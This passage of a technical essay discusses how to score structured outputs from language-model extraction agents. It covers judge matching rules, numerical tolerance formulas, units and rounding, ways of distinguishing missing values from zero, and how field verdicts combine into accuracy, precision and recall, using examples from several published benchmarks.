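Even after correct alignment, two text values can express the same fact in different words, and how much difference is acceptable depends on the field. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) describes this problem in work for the German central bank, which lends money against securities such as bonds and must check each prospectus to see whether the security qualifies as collateral. The team used language models to extract details such as the currency, principal amount and instrument type. About a third of the prospectuses are in both German and English, and the text often contains errors from PDF conversion.

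The judge, Mistral Small 3.1, had separate instructions for each field. Some were specific, such as a rule that different subtypes of the same type of instrument are equivalent. Others were general rules to ignore conversion errors and differences in formatting, language, and singular or plural forms. The judge saw only the two strings and these instructions, not the prospectus, and returned a similarity score with a reason. The reasons helped the team improve the instructions.

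A prospectus can state the same fact in several places, so the ground truth sometimes had several passages for one field. An extracted value counted as correct if it was more than 80% similar to at least one of them.

The team also scored the same values with fuzzy string matching, which measures how many characters or words two strings share. It worked surprisingly well for such a simple method, but it misses equivalents such as "nachrangig" and "subordinated", or "in full" and "100% of the amount". It also handles large numbers badly. "USD 10.000,00" and "USD 100.000,00" (ten thousand and a hundred thousand dollars in German notation) differ by only one character. A common formula, which divides twice the number of shared characters by the combined length, gives them a score of 26/27, or 96%, well above the threshold.

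The judge gave the extraction models scores at least as high as fuzzy matching did on every field except the principal amount. Hamotskyi and colleagues think this exception confirms that fuzzy matching is too generous with numbers, which is plausible. The higher scores on other fields are harder to interpret, because the judge could have accepted more valid paraphrases or more wrong answers. The team found no systematic problem in spot checks, but did not compare the judge with human labels. They would have chosen fuzzy matching for a simpler task in English, with one correct passage per field and no large numbers.

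### How broad can a match be?

A broad matching rule can hide a difference between two values, as one of the judge's published verdicts shows. The ground truth was "Inhaberschuldverschreibung", a bearer bond, which belongs to whoever holds it. The extracted value was "Schuldverschreibungen", which means bonds or debt securities in general. The judge gave a perfect score because a bearer bond is a type of bond. That match may be good enough for deciding whether the security is a bond or a share. It would be a false pass for a database that records who can claim payment, because the extracted value doesn't identify the security as a bearer bond.

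*WideSearch* has a similar case in a sample key mapping for a table of AI models, where "doubao-1.6" is mapped to "Seed-Thinking v1.6". The benchmark's experiments ran Doubao-Seed-1.6 both with and without extended reasoning, and the results differed, so "doubao-1.6" could refer to either mode. The same sample keeps the two modes of Gemini 2.5 Flash apart, but both the agent's list and the correct one name those modes separately.

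Yoon and colleagues have the judge accept an answer only if it refers to the same thing as the correct answer. For text answers, their prompt allows a shortened name, such as "Diego Maradona" for "Diego Armando Maradona", and a former name, such as "UEFA Cup" for "Europa League". It also includes the rule "Related is not the same", which excludes things that are close to the right one or often confused with it, such as Brooklyn for Queens.

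A judge can misapply even a clear rule. In one training case, a single judge vote wrongly matched "Charles III" with "Charles Emmanuel III", a different king, but the majority of five votes was correct. Across the training runs, a single vote differed from the majority in 8.2% of cases. The rate was 12.2% for tasks that end in a database query, where the judge compares whole tables, and 1.2% for tasks that end in a web search and a text answer. These figures measure the stability of the verdicts rather than their accuracy, because the majority can also be wrong.

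Before scoring any agent, a team can test for overly broad matching by having the judge compare the ground truth with itself. Each field and record should match its own copy and nothing else. If the judge also pairs the average over all days with the average over days with sufficient wear time, or one of Martin's orders with the other, the team needs to specify in the instructions the detail that distinguishes them.

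## How is numerical tolerance defined, and can a judge apply it?

After pairing two numerical fields, a judge must decide whether their values are close enough to count as the same. Code can do this with one line of arithmetic, but someone must first choose the formula. "Within 1%" fits several formulas, and the same pair of values sometimes passes under one and fails under another.

### Absolute, relative and combined tolerance

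Let $t$ be the true value and $a$ the agent's value. An absolute tolerance allows a fixed difference $\varepsilon$, in the same unit as the values:

$$|a - t| \le \varepsilon$$

A relative tolerance allows a fixed share $\rho$ of the true value:

$$|a - t| \le \rho\,|t|$$

A combined tolerance sets both limits and applies the larger one:

$$|a - t| \le \max(\varepsilon,\ \rho\,|t|)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 1%. If the true value is 20, 1% of it is 0.2, so the larger limit applies and the agent may be off by up to 0.5. If the true value is 200, 1% of it is 2, so the agent may be off by up to 2. Python's `math.isclose` also uses the larger limit, but `isclose` in the numerical library NumPy adds the two, which would allow errors of up to 0.7 and 2.5 in these examples.

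### What the percentage is a share of

A relative tolerance can be a share of the true value, of the larger of the two values, or of their mean. Python's `math.isclose` uses the larger value. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025), the judge checks free-form exam answers against reference answers, and its prompt requires the difference divided by the mean to be less than 1%.

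For a true value of 100, the three versions accept these answers:

| Share of | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 99.000 to 101.000 | 95.00 to 105.00 | 90.00 to 110.00 |
| Larger value | 99.000 to 101.010 | 95.00 to 105.26 | 90.00 to 111.11 |
| Mean of both | 99.005 to 101.005 | 95.12 to 105.13 | 90.48 to 110.53 |

At a 1% tolerance, it rarely matters which value the percentage is taken of. But if the true value is 100, an answer of 99 passes when the tolerance is a share of the true value and fails when it is a share of the mean of the two values, because 1/99.5 is 1.005%. At 10%, an answer of 111 passes only if the tolerance is a share of the larger value.

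If the tolerance is a share of the larger value or of the mean, swapping the two numbers doesn't change the verdict. This is useful when neither number is the truth, such as when a team compares two runs of one agent. A scorer with a ground truth doesn't need this property, and a share of the true value is easier to explain.

The formula in Chandak and colleagues' prompt also fails for negative numbers, because it takes the absolute value of the difference but not of the mean. If the true value is -100 and the answer is -50, the formula gives 50 divided by -75, or -67%, which is less than 1%. A language model would probably apply the formula as intended, but code that implemented it as written would accept any pair of negative numbers.

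### Zeros, small counts and percentages

When the true value is 0, a relative tolerance allows no error, because 1% of 0 is 0. That is right for the shop's returned items, where the only correct count is 0, but wrong for a measured or calculated quantity, such as an account balance that should be 0 but comes out as 0.0000001 after many additions. Dividing the error by the larger of the two values or by their mean doesn't help, because any nonzero answer is then off by 100% or 200%, respectively.

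Code that divides by the true value also fails when that value is zero. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) includes a grading prompt that prevents this by never letting the denominator fall below one billionth. But with a 1% tolerance, the formula then accepts only answers within a hundred-billionth of zero when the true value is zero, which is still too strict for the account balance. A combined tolerance solves both problems because its absolute part still applies at zero.

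Under a 1% tolerance, a count of 3 has to be exact, because 1% of 3 is 0.03. A count that is off by one passes only if the true count is at least 100. For the shop's 412 orders, the limit is 4.12, so any count from 408 to 416 passes. If any wrong count matters, exact match is safer for all counts.

A tolerance of "1%" is ambiguous when the value being scored is itself a percentage. In the two-day glucose record, a time in range of 71.4% against a true value of 70.5% passes if "1%" means one percentage point and fails if it means 1% of the true value.

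For any true value below 100%, a tolerance of one percentage point is more lenient than a relative tolerance of 1%, and the gap widens as the value shrinks. If the true value is 2%, the first accepts anything from 1% to 3%, while the second accepts only 1.98% to 2.02%. If the agent writes percentages as decimals, such as 0.705 for 70.5%, one percentage point is 0.01, and a scorer that still uses a limit of 1 will accept any answer from 0% to 100%.

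With an absolute tolerance of 1, the sentinel value -1 matches a true zero. Cui and colleagues' prompt distinguishes the two for time in range, but a judge that treats the "1%" tolerance as one percentage point will find a difference of exactly 1 and accept the match. A scorer should therefore check for sentinel values before applying any tolerance.

### Published tolerances and the reasons for them

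Serrao and colleagues let a model suggest the tolerance, but other teams set it in advance. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract solar cell measurements from research papers. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) hid statistical patterns in public datasets and asked agents to find them. Alzubi and colleagues tested an agent on questions about figures in old US Treasury bulletins.

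| Source | Values | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | Numerical exam answers | Less than 1% of the mean |
| Shabih and colleagues | Efficiency and fill factor | 0.1 percentage points |
| Shabih and colleagues | Voltage | 0.01 V |
| Shabih and colleagues | Current density | 0.1 mA/cm² |
| Shabih and colleagues | All other numbers | 1% relative |
| Jia and colleagues | Numerical findings | 5% relative |
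| Alzubi and colleagues | Treasury figures | None in the main result; 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10% for comparison |

The limits for solar cells are stricter than they look. For a cell with a current density of 24.0 mA/cm², a voltage of 1.10 V and a fill factor (a measure of how close the cell comes to its ideal power) of 80.0%, the absolute limits allow errors of about 0.4%, 0.9% and 0.1% of these values, all tighter than the 1% allowed for other numbers. Each limit is roughly one unit in the last digit of the figure, so it allows a rounding difference but little else.

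Shabih and colleagues use a related limit to catch inconsistent records. A cell's efficiency in percent should equal its current density times its voltage times its fill factor, divided by 100. For the cell above, that is 21.12%. Their software discards a record if the reported efficiency differs from the calculated one by more than 0.2 percentage points, a margin chosen to allow for rounding.

The arithmetic supports this choice. Rounding the current density can shift the calculated efficiency by up to 0.04 points, rounding the voltage by up to 0.10, and rounding the fill factor by up to 0.01. Rounding the reported efficiency to one decimal adds at most 0.05, for a maximum total of 0.20. But if a paper gives the fill factor only as a whole percentage, the total rises to 0.32, and the check could discard a correct record. Other teams can derive a tolerance in the same way, by calculating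 how much two correct answers could differ.

Jia and colleagues give no reason for their 5% tolerance, but a wide tolerance makes sense for some of their questions. One type asks which column has a peak effect on an outcome and at what value the peak occurs. The reference answer is an estimate, the average of the peaks of two fitted curves, and another sound method would give a slightly different number.

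However, a relative limit does not suit every column. If the ground truth is that houses built in 1960 sold for the most, a 5% tolerance would accept any year from 1862 to 2058. A percentage of a value is meaningful only if the scale has a natural zero, and calendar years do not have one.

For sums of money, even a 1% tolerance can be loose. On the shop's revenue of 1,234,567.89, a 1% tolerance allows an error of about 12,346, and 0.1% allows about 1,235. The agent's rounded figure would pass under either.

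### How the tolerance changes a result

EvoSkill is a method for improving an agent by analysing its failures and writing reusable instructions, called skills, to prevent them. Alzubi and colleagues report the agent's accuracy on the Treasury questions with and without the best set of skills:

| Tolerance | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 60.6% | 68.1% | 7.5 |
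| 0.1% | 66.3% | 70.8% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 72.8% | 77.1% | 4.3 |
| 5% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 79.7% | 82.4% | 2.7 |

(The paper's text gives 67.9% instead of 68.1% for the exact-match result with skills.) Changing only the tolerance moves the agent's accuracy by 19 points, far more than adding the skills does. Loosening the tolerance from exact match to 0.1% also cuts the skills' 7.5-point gain by 3 points, which suggests that part of the gain came from more precise figures rather than from finding the right ones. Each configuration ran only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

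While developing the skills, the team used a graded score instead of a single limit. It checks the answer against five tolerances $\tau$ (0, 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%) and gives the stricter ones more weight:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\,p(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau} w(\tau)}, \qquad w(\tau) = \frac{1}{1 + 20\tau}$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is 1 if the answer passes at tolerance $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The five weights are 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33, which add up to 3.33. An answer off by 2% passes only the last three checks, so its score is 1.50/3.33, or 0.45.

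| Relative error | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Up to 1% | 0.70 |
| Over 1%, up to 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Over 2.5%, up to 5% | 0.25 |
| Over 5%, up to 10% | 0.10 |
| Over 10% | 0 |

The team analyses any answer scoring below 0.8 as a failure. But an inexact answer can't score above 0.70, so the graded score flags the same failures as exact match would. The shop's revenue, off by 11 cents in over a million, would be one of them. The partial credit could still matter for comparing the average scores of different versions of the agent.

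### Units, scale words and rounding

No sensible tolerance can make up for a difference in units. "2.4 billion" and "2,400 million" are the same amount, but comparing 2.4 with 2,400 gives a thousandfold difference. Alzubi and colleagues' scorer, which is ordinary code, searches for words such as "million" and "billion" within 20 characters of each number and converts the number before comparing. This handles the usual phrasing but would miss the scale in "2,450 (all figures are in millions)", where "millions" falls just outside the 20-character limit.

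The same scorer ignores numbers from 1900 to 2100 in the agent's reply to avoid mistaking dates for answers, unless the true answer is a year or contains a substantial amount of text. This rule can discard a valid answer when an ordinary quantity falls in that range. For example, if the true value is 1890 and the agent answers 1905, the error is only 0.8%, which is within a 1% tolerance, but the scorer would discard the answer as a year.

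Shabih and colleagues use a Python library to convert every measurement to a standard unit before scoring. Absolute tolerances require this conversion. Voltages of 548 and 550 millivolts differ by 0.002 V, well within the 0.01 V limit, but a scorer that skipped the conversion would calculate a difference of 2 and reject the match.

A relative tolerance usually accepts the same answers in any unit, but temperature is an exception. One percent of 100 °C is 1 degree, but 1% of the same temperature in kelvins (373.15 K) is 3.7 degrees. Shabih and colleagues convert temperatures to Celsius, so their limit is stricter.

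Rounding to a fixed number of decimals causes a larger relative error in small numbers than in large ones. The "96.12" that CORE-Bench rejected differs from the expected answer by 0.005%, so it would have passed even a 0.1% tolerance. But if an agent rounds 0.0149 to two decimals, it gets 0.01, an error of 33%. When a task allows rounding to two decimals, an absolute tolerance of 0.005 is therefore a better fit than a relative one.

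Logarithms can turn a tiny rounding difference into a large one. In *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases*, Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues (2026) extracted data on drugs that make cells break down harmful proteins. A common measure is the DC50, the concentration at which a drug reaches half its maximum effect, which some papers report as a negative logarithm. The team found small mismatches because sources kept different numbers of decimals after converting the logarithm back to a concentration.

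A logarithmic value of 7.3 corresponds to 50.1 nanomolar (nM) and 7.32 to 47.9 nM, a difference of more than 4%. Applying a 1% tolerance before the conversion is far too lenient, because 1% of 7.3 is 0.073, which would accept any concentration between about 42 and 59 nM.

Computers also round numbers internally, which can change the result when the difference between two values exactly equals the limit. In Python, 1.11 minus 1.10 gives 0.010000000000000009, so a test with a limit of 0.01 rejects the pair. The same test with a limit of 0.1 accepts 21.4 for 21.3. Adding a tiny margin to the limit, such as a billionth, removes the inconsistency.

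### Ranges and inequalities

Some true answers are ranges rather than single numbers. A paper may report a DC50 as "<10 nM" because the drug already worked at the lowest concentration the researchers tried. If an agent returns "10 nM", it has turned an upper limit into a measurement, which makes the drug look weaker than it is. A scorer that compares only the numbers accepts this answer because both values contain 10.

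Rao and colleagues prompt the extraction model to keep the symbols ~, < and >. Their scorer then applies fixed rules that take these symbols into account, and uses a language model only for terminology, such as whether two names refer to the same cell line.

One reasonable set of rules would treat some invented cases as follows:

| Truth | Agent | Numbers alone | With symbols and units |
|---|---|---|---|
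| <10 nM | 10 nM | Match | Mismatch: a limit is not a measurement |
| <10 nM | <0.01 µM | Mismatch | Match: same limit in another unit |
| <10 nM | 5 nM | Mismatch | Mismatch: possible, but the source does not report it |
| ~50 nM | 50 nM | Match | Match, if the task does not require the symbol |
| 10–20 nM | 15 nM | Unclear | Mismatch: the agent replaced a range with its midpoint |

The correct score for the last two rows depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a rough estimate of a drug's strength might accept 15 nM for a range of 10 to 20 nM. For a database meant to reproduce each paper's reported values, both ends of the range should match, each within the usual tolerance. If the prompt gives only a percentage, the judge has to choose between these readings.

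### Does a judge keep to the limit?

To apply a tolerance, a judge must read both numbers, account for their units, calculate the difference and compare it with the limit. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, tested part of this process. They checked by hand how three models graded answers to grade-school mathematics problems, with 100 verdicts for each model:

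| Judge | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |

Every error involved units. The prompt listed "10", "10.00", "$10" and "$10.00" as equivalent but had no rule for other units. The judge therefore had to decide whether, for example, "3" is an acceptable answer when the reference is "3 hours". Gemma was too lenient about such cases and GPT-4o too strict. If the percentages are shares of all 100 verdicts, which the paper does not make clear, the two judges' scores for the same agent could differ by 25 points.

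The team found that the judges still agreed on which agents were better. A consistent bias can make every score wrong without changing the ranking. The team chose Gemini 1.5 Pro for mathematics despite its higher cost, and kept Gemma for questions with text answers, where it made 4% false passes and 1% false fails.

All three models tested date from 2024, and current judges are probably better. The prompt also set no numerical tolerance, so the test shows how judges handle units but not whether they stick to a tolerance such as 1%.

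Chandak and colleagues' prompt does state a limit, and their judges did well overall. They measured the judges' agreement with a rule-based checker on hard problems from a mathematics benchmark, using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement and is similar to Cohen's kappa. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98.

A judge can have high overall agreement even if it often makes mistakes near the limit, because most wrong answers are far from the truth. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 answers have an error between 0.5% and 1.5%. A judge that guesses on those 20 and gets all the others right will make about 10 mistakes and be correct 99% of the time. Chandak and colleagues don't report results for such cases separately. The study's human graders also had a limit of 1%, but they entered the numbers into a small calculator instead of estimating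 the error.

Several teams avoid the problem by using code to compare numbers. Shabih and colleagues, Rao and colleagues, and Alzubi and colleagues apply fixed rules in their main evaluations. Jia and colleagues do the same for clear numerical answers and send the rest to a judge, GPT-4o mini, whose prompt includes the 5% rule.

However, that prompt states the tolerance only for "a single numeric value", and some questions ask for both a column and a value. Under the benchmark's rules, an answer with the right column and a value outside the tolerance is partially correct, which does not count toward the reported accuracy. An answer with the right column and a value that is 3% off should count as correct, but the judge has no explicit instruction to apply the tolerance to it.

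A team that wants the judge to compare numbers can test it without human labels, because code can calculate the right verdicts. For example, if the true glucose average is 152.0 and the tolerance is 1% of the true value, an answer can differ by up to 1.52, so the judge should accept 150.5 and 153.5 and reject 150.4 and 153.6. The team can repeat the test with very large and very small numbers, negative numbers, and different units. If the judge makes mistakes, the team can have it return each number with its unit and any inequality sign, then use code to convert the units and compare the values.

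## How are missing data kept apart from zero?

If someone with diabetes wears a glucose sensor all day and has no low-glucose events, that is good news, but if they didn't wear the sensor, nobody knows how many events they had. An agent that reports 0 in both cases gives false reassurance about the unmonitored day.

Recording missing data as zero also distorts summaries. Suppose a user wore the sensor on 20 days of a 30-day month and had no low-glucose events on 16 of them, or 80%. If the agent records 0 events for each of the 10 days without a sensor, the share of days without events rises to 26 of 30, or 87%. The same mistake makes time in range look worse, lowering an average of 76% over the 20 monitored days to 51% over all 30. Cui and colleagues' toolkit has functions for both kinds of summary.

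### The states of a field

A field can be in one of six states. All the examples below except the last use the number of low-glucose events in a day.

| State | In the dictionary | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Value | `"low_events": 3` | The sensor recorded three events |
| True zero | `"low_events": 0` | The sensor was on and recorded no events |
| Null | `"low_events": null` | The agent reports that it has no value |
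| Absent field | No `low_events` field | Unclear: the agent found no data or forgot the field |
| Sentinel value | `"low_events": -1` | No data, by convention |
| Not applicable | `"minutes_per_event": "n/a"` | There were no events, so they have no average length |

"Not applicable" differs from null because more data would not supply a value. For example, if a sensor worked all day and no events happened, there is no event length to report.

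A sentinel value is safe only if no real result can equal it. A count of events can't be -1, but time in range can change by -1 percentage point from one week to the next. If -1 also means "no data", a scorer can't tell a slight decline from a missing week.

Even a zero calculated from real readings can be wrong if the sensor missed part of the period. CGM-Agent's toolkit flags a result if the sensor recorded less than 70% of the period. A day just above that threshold can still have seven hours without readings, long enough to miss a low during the night. The agent's first stage can therefore add wear time to a question, so the user sees how much data the answer is based on.

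### A verdict for every combination

The next table gives a verdict for each combination of states. It applies when zero is a possible result for the field, and null, an absent field and -1 all mean "no data".

| Ground truth | Agent: value | Agent: 0 | Agent: null | Agent: absent | Agent: -1 | Agent: n/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Compare | Wrong value | Omission | Omission | Omission | Omission |
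| True zero | Wrong value | Match | Omission | Omission | Omission | Omission |
| Null | Spurious | Spurious | Match | Same meaning | Same meaning | Wrong reason |
| Absent | Extra | Extra | Same meaning | Nothing to score | Same meaning | Wrong reason |
| -1 | Spurious | Spurious | Same meaning | Same meaning | Match | Wrong reason |
| Not applicable | Spurious | Spurious | Wrong reason | Wrong reason | Wrong reason | Match |

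"Compare" means that the scorer applies the field's usual rule, such as a tolerance.

"Same meaning" means that the output and the ground truth both report no data but write it differently. A scorer can accept this or require the agreed notation. The notation matters if other software will use the output, because a program that calculates averages may skip a null but include a -1.

"Wrong reason" means that neither the agent's output nor the ground truth gives a value, but one reports no data and the other marks the question as inapplicable. This mismatch is acceptable only if no one will use the reason.

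An "extra" field is one that the agent returned but the ground truth does not contain. If the ground truth lists every field that has a value, the extra field is spurious. If the ground truth lists only the requested fields, the extra field may be correct, and the scorer should ignore it.

Under these rules, the null in the shop owner's dictionary is an omission, because the true number of returns is 0. The reverse error, writing 0 where the ground truth has null, is more dangerous in the glucose example because it makes an unmonitored day look like a good one.

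A scorer can't determine why the agent wrote a 0. If the true number of events is 3, an agent that miscounted and an agent that found no data may both return 0, and the scorer labels both "wrong value". Only a record of the agent's function calls could show the difference.

### Checking states before values

Ferguson and colleagues' *ExtractBench* reduces these states to three: present, null and missing, where "missing" means the field is absent from the output. Zero counts as present, like any other number, so it needs no special rule to keep it apart from null. A sentinel value such as -1 would also count as present, so a team that uses one would have to convert it to null before scoring.

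These states let the scorer separate omissions (a missing field where the ground truth has a value) from spurious values, which Ferguson and colleagues call hallucinations. They distinguish the two because omissions lose true information, while spurious values add false information.

Their scorer checks the two states before it compares any values, whichever scoring method the field uses. Otherwise, a lenient comparison could miss a difference in state. For example, a judge that compares texts by meaning might accept "none" for a null, even though "none" could be a real finding.

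The paper doesn't specify a verdict for a field that is null in the ground truth and absent from the output. This combination could be common because the published extraction prompt has no rule for when to write null and when to omit a field. Two models that both found nothing could therefore produce different outputs.

A scorer has to align the fields before marking any as missing, because a renamed field otherwise looks missing. Ordinary code can then check for nulls and sentinel values, and the judge is needed only for pairs in which both fields contain a value. Text such as "not reported" is harder for code to recognise, unless the team lists every accepted phrase.

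### Why -1 equals 0 for wear time but not for events

Wear time measures how much of the day the sensor recorded. If it recorded nothing, wear time is 0% and the day's other measures have no data. For wear time, both 0 and -1 in the dictionary therefore mean that there are no readings.

Event counts and time in range describe what the sensor recorded, so either can be zero only if there were readings. Zero low-glucose events is a good result, but a time in range of 0% is alarming because every reading was too high or too low. A value of -1 supports neither conclusion. Cui and colleagues give the same reason in their prompt, which states that 0 and -1 represent different clinical states for these fields.

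To extend the exception to other fields, a judge needs to know whether 0 is a possible result and what it would mean. The prompt names only wear time (or usage), event counts and time in range, but the agent can return more:

| Field | What 0 means | Equivalent to -1? | Named in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear time | The sensor recorded nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Low-glucose events | No events while the sensor was on | No | Yes |
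| Time in range | Every reading was outside the range | No | Yes |
| Time below range | No reading was too low | No | No |
| Mean glucose | Impossible as a real result | Yes, in effect | No |
| Yes-or-no answer | "No" | No | No |
| Days with good wear time | No day had enough readings | Not quite | Unclear |

Mean glucose can't be 0 in a living person, so a 0 must be a placeholder. A reader would probably recognise this, but a program that averages several days might include the 0 as a real value.

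In a yes-or-no answer, 0 means "no", so a 0 returned for missing data looks like a normal reply. If a user asks whether poor sleep raised their glucose and the agent has no sleep log, it should return -1, because the data can't support a definite "no".

The number of days with good wear time is the hardest case because the prompt can be read to support either verdict. Its name suggests that the wear-time exception applies, but it is a count. A result of 0 means that no day reached the 70% threshold, even if several days have some readings.

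The judge receives field names and values but no definitions, so it has to infer from names such as `days_with_good_weartime` how a field represents missing data and whether 0 is a possible result. A team could add a short description of each field with this information.

### When every kind of "nothing" counts as the same

Some scorers deliberately ignore the difference between null and zero. *CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 3,427 questions about consumer complaints, hospital discharge notes and police reports. If the correct answer is null, empty or zero, its judge accepts "NONE", "no answer", an empty list, 0 or anything similar.

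The paper doesn't explain this rule, but the reason may be that the correct answers come from queries in SQL, a database language. If no record meets the conditions, SQL returns 0 for a count, null for a sum and an empty result for a list. All three can mean that nothing qualified, so a lenient rule avoids penalising a model for choosing one over another. In the main experiment, the model also receives every record that contributes to the correct answer, so a zero is unlikely to result from missing records.

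However, under this rule the score doesn't show whether the model found the answer or failed to find one. Two of the published prompts instruct models to reply "NONE" or give an empty list if the table can't answer the question. Suppose a model must count the police reports that mention a missing person, and the correct count is 0. A model that replies "NONE" gets the same credit from the judge as one that read about 40 reports and found no such case.

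The benchmark's main score partly offsets this. It combines the judge's verdict with the word overlap between the two answers, and is zero if either is zero. "NONE" and "0" share no words, so unless the software first converts them to the same form, the answer gets no credit in the main score even though the judge accepted it.

The distinction can also be lost before scoring begins. The team's prompt for extracting facts from the records uses null for unknown text and numbers, but false for unknown yes-or-no facts. A complaint that doesn't mention a refund is therefore recorded the same way as one that states there was no refund. If a database query uses that field, the ambiguity becomes part of the ground truth.

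### When "not reported" needs its own label

Vieira-Vieira and colleagues recorded, among other details from old animal studies, whether the animals had fasted before a blood test. They excluded studies where fasting status was unclear or not found. Counting those studies as unfasted could have distorted the results, because fasting was associated with 13% lower glucose in monkeys. Only 12 of the monkey studies in the analysis used unfasted animals, so adding a few with unknown status could have changed that group considerably.

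Their judge has three labels for missing values:

- **"Not Extracted"** covers an omission. For example, the reference names the animals' supplier but the extraction model gives no clear answer.
- **"No Curation and Not Extracted"** applies when neither side has a value.
- **"No Curation and Extracted"** covers a spurious value, such as "fasted" when the reference has "Not Available".

The team's published example of the judge's prompt treats an empty answer, "Not Found", "Not Reported" and "Not Available" as equivalent, but not "Not applicable". Its only verdicts are correct, partially correct and incorrect, so the labels for missing values presumably come from another version of the prompt or a separate step, which the paper doesn't describe.

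For 14 of the fields, the study uses the opposite rule and treats an unmentioned item as "no". If a report doesn't mention an electrocardiogram, for example, the system records that there are no electrocardiogram results. This is reasonable for a major procedure that the report would normally describe, but it would be riskier for fasting, which a report could easily leave out.

The labels still can't show whether the model missed a detail or the report didn't contain it. When a report lacked a detail, the people who prepared the reference values sometimes found it in other company records. The extraction model had only the report, so a correct "not reported" could count as an omission.

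### When only the document counts

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by restricting the ground truth to what the document contains. In its benchmark, models fill in 30 fields about a machine-learning dataset, such as its licence and known biases, from the paper that describes it. If the paper doesn't document a field, the correct value is null, even if the information is available elsewhere. In the human-checked part of the benchmark, 27.7% of the fields are null.

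The scorer penalises any content in a field that should be null, and skips the field if the model leaves it empty. This suits documentation that people will attribute to the paper's authors, because an invented statement about bias or personal data would misrepresent them. But the scorer also penalises true information from other sources. Three of the study's agent designs can look up some fields in outside databases, so a correct licence from the dataset's web page could count as spurious.

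Avoiding spurious values can also lead to more omissions. One agent design fills in a field only if the paper discusses it explicitly, and deletes long answers if it can't find their supporting quotations in the paper. It left 14.8% of the responsible-use fields that the papers did document empty, compared with 2.4% for a simpler method that extracted everything in one step. A scorer that counted spurious values and omissions together would not show this trade-off.

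### When every field has a value

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) uses code instead of an LLM judge to score data extracted from 995 short messages, such as IT support requests and equipment loans. The code counts both an absent field and a null as a missing value. An absent field also lowers a separate score for field names, so it is penalized more than a null.

This rule works because every message contains all the information the model needs, so a null or an absent field means the model missed something. But the benchmark has no fields that should be empty, so it can't measure how often a model would invent a value for one.

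A scorer can also favor guessing over reporting that a value is missing. When the team compared prompts, it deducted two points for a missing value and one for a wrong value. A model that can't determine how many tablets someone borrowed would therefore lose fewer points by writing 0 than by writing null. The team penalized missing values more because someone has to fill them in later. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the team warns that a wrong value can silently cause errors in later steps, while a missing field is often less serious.

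The required output format can have a similar effect. The published schemas require text or whole numbers and don't allow null, so a model has no permitted way to report missing data and has to put something else in the field. The team first gave models the schema only as an instruction, then also had the software enforce it. With enforcement, the number of faulty outputs with a missing value fell from about 43 to 3 for the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. But the total number of faulty outputs rose from 561 to 631, and all 631 contained a wrong value.

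### The same answers under six conventions

The table below applies each convention to a count of low-glucose events. "Nothing" in it means a null, an absent field or any other notation the project uses for missing data.

| Convention | Truth is 0, agent gives nothing | Truth is nothing, agent gives 0 | Both give nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ExtractBench* | Omission if the field is absent | Spurious value | Unspecified for null against absent |
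| Cui and colleagues | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Vieira-Vieira and colleagues | False negative | False positive | True negative |
| Arda and colleagues | Missed value | Penalised | Skipped |
| Tenckhoff and colleagues | Missing value | Cannot occur | Cannot occur |

Cui and colleagues' prompt makes an exception for wear time, and it is unclear how the judge would score an agent that omits the field when the true wear time is 0. The judge could treat the 0 as "no data", which would match the missing field, or as a valid value, which would not.

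How a scorer counts fields where both sides have nothing can also change an agent's total score considerably.

### What the accuracy checks leave open

A clear convention helps only if the judge follows it. Neither Cui and colleagues nor Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report directly testing whether their judge distinguishes null from zero where it should, or treats them as equal where the rules allow it.

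Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared their judge with human decisions on 750 answers and found a kappa of 0.91. They report the result separately for complaints, hospital notes and police reports, but not for questions whose correct answer is null, empty or zero. If 20 of the 750 answers were to such questions and the judge got every one wrong, overall agreement would fall by less than three percentage points.

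High agreement also can't show that the convention is suitable. If the human reviewers accept "NONE" for a count of 0, they will agree with a judge that does the same, even when the model returned "NONE" because it couldn't answer the question.

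## How do individual verdicts become a score?

Once every field has a verdict, the scorer combines the verdicts into a score. That score depends heavily on which fields the scorer counts.

Suppose an agent's output has 100 fields, and 60 of them are empty in both the output and the ground truth. The verdicts below are invented.

| Verdict | Symbol | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | c | 30 |
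| Wrong value | w | 4 |
| Omission | o | 5 |
| Spurious value | s | 1 |
| Empty in both | e | 60 |

These five counts produce six different scores:

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, shared absences counted | (c + e) / (c + w + o + s + e) | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| Accuracy, shared absences excluded | c / (c + w + o + s) | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Value accuracy | c / (c + w) | 30/34 = 0.88 |
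| Precision | c / (c + w + s) | 30/35 = 0.86 |
| Recall | c / (c + w + o) | 30/39 = 0.77 |
| F1 | 2c / (2c + 2w + o + s) | 60/74 = 0.81 |

### The right fields and the right values

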